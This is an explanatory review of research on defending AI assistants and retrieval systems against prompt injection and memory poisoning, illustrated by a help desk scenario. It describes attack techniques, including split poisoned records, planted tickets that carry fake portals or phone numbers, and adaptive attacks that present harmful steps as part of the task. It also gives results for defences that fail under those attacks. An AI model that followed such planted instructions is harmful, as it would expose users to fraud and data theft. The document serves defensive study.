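Checking one record at a time catches single harmful statements well but often misses an attack split across several records. For example, one note might mention that IT has opened a second password portal, another that it is faster, and a third might give its address, with none looking wrong on its own. Ranking records by source works better against these split attacks, probably because demoting one piece is enough to break the set. The combined defence checks records before saving them, filters unusual ones and reranks at retrieval, and it lowers accuracy by less than one point. The filter for improbable text eliminated a third of the correct answers and stopped almost no attacks. All these attacks were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker would probably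 do better.

Sunil and colleagues found that a memory filter can fail by rejecting everything or by accepting poisoned records. Their system gives each proposed record a trust score from 0 to 1, based on signs such as suspicious wording, unsafe code and relevance to the question. It stores only records with high scores and gives them less weight as they age. With GPT-4o mini, it rejected all 23 candidate records, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were poisoned. Every accepted record had a score of 1, so the later check at retrieval would not have removed any.

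The scoring also compared the agent's answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital would not have. The idea may still work with better settings. When Gao and colleagues tested the same team's two defences on their own cases, attacks succeeded 27% and 31% of the time, and accuracy without an attack stayed at 93% or higher.

Filters built to detect prompt injection offer only partial protection for memory. Dash and colleagues tested four of them. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters, caught 67.7% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless inputs. DataFilter caught 23.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 53.3% of harmless inputs. PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Retraining a third filter, PIGuard,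 on memory attacks raised its detection rate from 38.3% to 47.7% and its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

If one ticket in 1,000 is hostile, PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate means the help desk's staff would have to review about 16 flagged tickets for each real attack they found.

Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a model that scans a document for hidden memory instructions and removes them. The best scanner scored above 0.96 for locating the instructions. They also trained small classifiers on the numbers a model computes internally while it reads. With 125 training documents, the classifiers separated poisoned from clean documents with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they need access to those internal numbers, which companies that rent a commercial model rarely have. Both methods looked for explicit attempts to plant a memory, which Dash and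 colleagues found to be the easier kind to detect.

Dash and colleagues recommend setting precise rules about what an agent may save and recording where each memory came from. The help desk could, for instance, let the assistant save only what the employee types, or have it ask her to approve anything taken from a document. The first rule would keep text from tickets out of the assistant's memory, but it would also exclude useful notes, such as which page of the manual solved her problem last week.

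### Labels, scanning and voting at retrieval

Permission checks at retrieval keep private files from unauthorized readers, but they don't stop attacks in a ticket that everyone is allowed to read. Ahmed and colleagues add two steps. Their software scans each retrieved chunk for known attack patterns and removes or flags the matches. It then labels every part of the request as system, retrieved or user text. The system prompt instructs the model to refuse instructions from a lower-ranked source that conflict with those from a higher-ranked one. On its own, this layer cut attack success from 71.4% to 51.8%, blocked 1.3% of harmless questions and added a median of 11.5 milliseconds.

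The full system also screens the user's question and checks the finished answer. It reduced attack success to 11.3% and added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds, about 2% of the 2.8 seconds that the ShiftRAG system took to answer a question.

The full system reportedly blocked 4.8% of harmless questions, but the retrieval and answer layers together blocked 7.4%, and adding a layer that screens questions should not lower that rate. Ahmed and colleagues explain the drop by fewer attacks reaching the last layer, but the rate counts only harmless questions. The true rate may therefore be 7% or more. Their attackers also knew nothing about the defence. Of the 32 attacks that got through, 12 did so because they used wording the filter had not learned.

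Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, take a different approach. They assume that a planted passage will sometimes reach the model, and use a vote to limit its effect. Their system, RobustRAG, has four steps:

1. The software divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, which may contain just one passage each.
2. The model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the others.
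3. The software extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. The software discards keywords with low counts, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again.

In simplified form, the software keeps a keyword w only if

number of answers containing w ≥ T

An attacker who controls m groups can add at most m to any count. If the threshold T is larger than m, a false keyword that appears in none of the honest answers is always discarded. If the help desk puts each of its five chunks in its own group and sets T to 2, a single planted ticket can't get a fraudster's phone number into the final answer. But if only one old ticket contains the fix for a rare fault, the vote discards that fix too.

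On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and ordinary retrieval answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. Unlike a measured success rate, this guarantee holds against attackers who adapt to the defence, but only if the number of planted passages the search returns stays within a set limit. The main tests assume one in ten. PoisonedRAG's original attack, which filled nearly all the retrieved places, would outnumber the genuine passages and defeat the defence. In tests with few planted passages, RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and of hidden instructions from over 90% to about 10%.

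The main drawback is the extra calls to the model. With five groups, the help desk would need five separate answers and a final one. If each call includes the system prompt, memories and conversation history, the total input rises from 12,550 tokens to about 62,800. At the GPT-5 prices used earlier, with caching, the input for 1,000 requests would cost about $11.00 instead of $4.44, and the extra output would add to that. The first five calls can run at the same time, but the final one has to wait for them, so the employee's wait could roughly double.

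### Warnings and markers in the prompt

A cheaper option is to tell the model in the system prompt not to save memories when a document asks it to. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a simple warning and a version optimised by GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt to fix its failures. They also tried putting markers around outside text with a strict reminder not to save anything inside them, and combining the markers with the simple warning.

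The table shows how often the answering model saved a false preference when it controlled its own memory. In each pair, the first figure is for the original attack and the second for a version adapted to the defended prompt.

| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Optimised prompt | Markers | Markers and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
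| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

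The simple warning stopped every attack on Gemini but almost none on GPT-5.5. The optimised prompt worked very well on all six models until the attack was adapted to it, and then Kimi saved nearly two thirds of the false preferences. Markers worked far better on Kimi but failed on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. A developer therefore has to retest a defensive prompt after switching models, even between two versions from the same company.

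Stronger attacks could exceed the low figures. On DeepSeek with markers, the adapted attack did worse than the original, which an attacker could have kept using, so the search for adapted attacks can't have found the strongest ones.

The simple warning and the optimised prompt did little harm to ordinary use, since all the models still saved memories when users directly asked them to. The effect on longer tasks is less predictable. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, using 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. Stronger instructions were the most effective single defence, but their effect on task completion varied by model. Safety filters designed for chat conversations worked poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's environment.

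### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of how published defences hold up against adaptive attackers. It tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Automated attackers repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and revised it, and more than 500 people competed to beat some of the same defences. The table covers eight of the prompt-injection defences.

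| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate models detect attacks | Above 90% each |
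| PIGuard | A separate model detects attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On a fixed set of attacks, attack success rates had been as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attackers often presented the harmful step as necessary to finish the user's task. Reminding the model of that task offers little protection against this. MELON runs the model twice, which roughly doubles the cost. It assumes that a hidden instruction will trigger the same tool call whatever the user asked for, so it fails if the instruction takes effect only in the real run.

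These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit computing power, and the attacks on detectors had access to the detector's confidence score. An outsider who files a help desk ticket doesn't see that score, although he could practise on the same commercial model. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates aren't comparable between defences because each had its own test. Still, on a subset of scenarios, the human participants succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that stacking several did not solve the problem.

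### Training against an automated attacker

MetaSecAlign and similar methods train a model on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier research on image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the attacks kept improving during training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI applied this idea to language models:

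1. The training software picks a task, a place where outside text enters it, and a harmful goal.
2. An attacking model tries out texts on a defending model and submits its best one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out.
4. The defending model continues its task with the hostile text in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the task.

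The last condition matters because a model could resist every attack by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods, which then become training material.

The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model and succeeded in more scenarios than human testers had. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company called its most robust model so far. The training took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, but it adds no step that would delay the finished model's answers. Wallace and colleagues still write that "robustness remains far from solved".

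A later test by Google DeepMind supports that assessment. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave 16 cooperating agents up to 320 tries to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The agents shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the model resisted every try.

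| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

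The three open-weight models at the bottom do well on ordinary tests of ability, so general capability alone doesn't make a model resistant to injection. The top row shows that results depend heavily on the choice of attacker. Gemini 4 Argon would have looked invulnerable if it had been tested against only the weaker one.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless tool calls as the attacker's goal, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task. This tests whether a model keeps to the user's instructions when the attacker's request doesn't look dangerous. The same model might more often resist an attempt to steal passwords. The researchers also switched off Google's external protections for its Gemini models. In a separate test with those protections on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 tries per scenario.

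### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

A company can also assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in a hostile document, and limit the harm this can do. The simplest limits are in ordinary software. The help desk's password tool can require the employee to confirm on her phone any reset the assistant requests. The chat window can block images from outside addresses, which closes the kind of route EchoLeak used to send data out.

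More elaborate designs split the work between two models, an approach that *IterInject* (2026) calls dual-LLM isolation and credits to earlier work by Willison and others. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, develops it into a complete system by separating control (which actions to take) from data (the text those actions use):

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tools to call and their order.
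2. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information the program needs, but it cannot call any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks it against a set of rules before every tool call.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find the latest ticket about her network fault and email her the fix. The first model plans to search for the ticket, extract the fix and email it to her address before either model reads the ticket. Hidden instructions in the ticket can change the text that the second model extracts, but they can't add a step or change the recipient. If the program needed an email address from the ticket, the rules could block the message or require her approval.

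This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack, so clever wording in a ticket doesn't help the attacker. However, it makes the assistant less flexible. The assistant can't plan in advance for a request such as "do whatever the ticket tells you to", because the right steps depend on the untrusted text. The second model also adds calls, and frequent requests for approval may train employees to click "yes" without reading.

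Limits on actions also don't make the information true. A false phone number in a ticket could pass through every step and reach the employee's inbox as the requested fix. RobustRAG's vote addresses that problem if there are enough accurate documents. Memory creates another gap, because a note based on a ticket must stay labelled as untrusted in later sessions.

### Better models or tighter limits

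Researchers disagree about which of these approaches a company should depend on. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which then helps train the next model. Making the model itself more robust appeals to developers because the assistant keeps its full range of abilities and the protection covers uses that nobody planned for. The Google DeepMind results are the best evidence that newer models can improve: resistance to the strongest attacker at 150 tries rose from 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Gemini 4 Argon. Ahmed and colleagues argued that a better model reduces attack success "marginally at best", but they tested only three models from 2024 or earlier.

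Supporters of limits on actions reply that a high resistance rate does not guarantee security. They argue that even a defence that fails only one time in eight is inadequate, because attackers can choose which scenarios to try. Their best evidence is the repeated failure of defences that had looked nearly perfect. This happened first in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, and then with Gemini 4 Argon, whose resistance rate fell from 100% to 66% as the attacker became stronger and more persistent. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should probably not rely on hardening the model alone.

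Much of the dispute is about whether defenders improve as fast as attackers, since both can use the newest models. The Google DeepMind data allow a rough check, because each Gemini model also attacked itself. At 150 tries, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted its own attacks in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and 4 Argon in 87%. Defence improved greatly between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and has roughly kept pace with attack since then. A company that stays on an older model does much worse against newer attackers. Gemini 3.7 Flash's resistance fell from 82% against its own attacks to 31% against those of Gemini 4 Argon.
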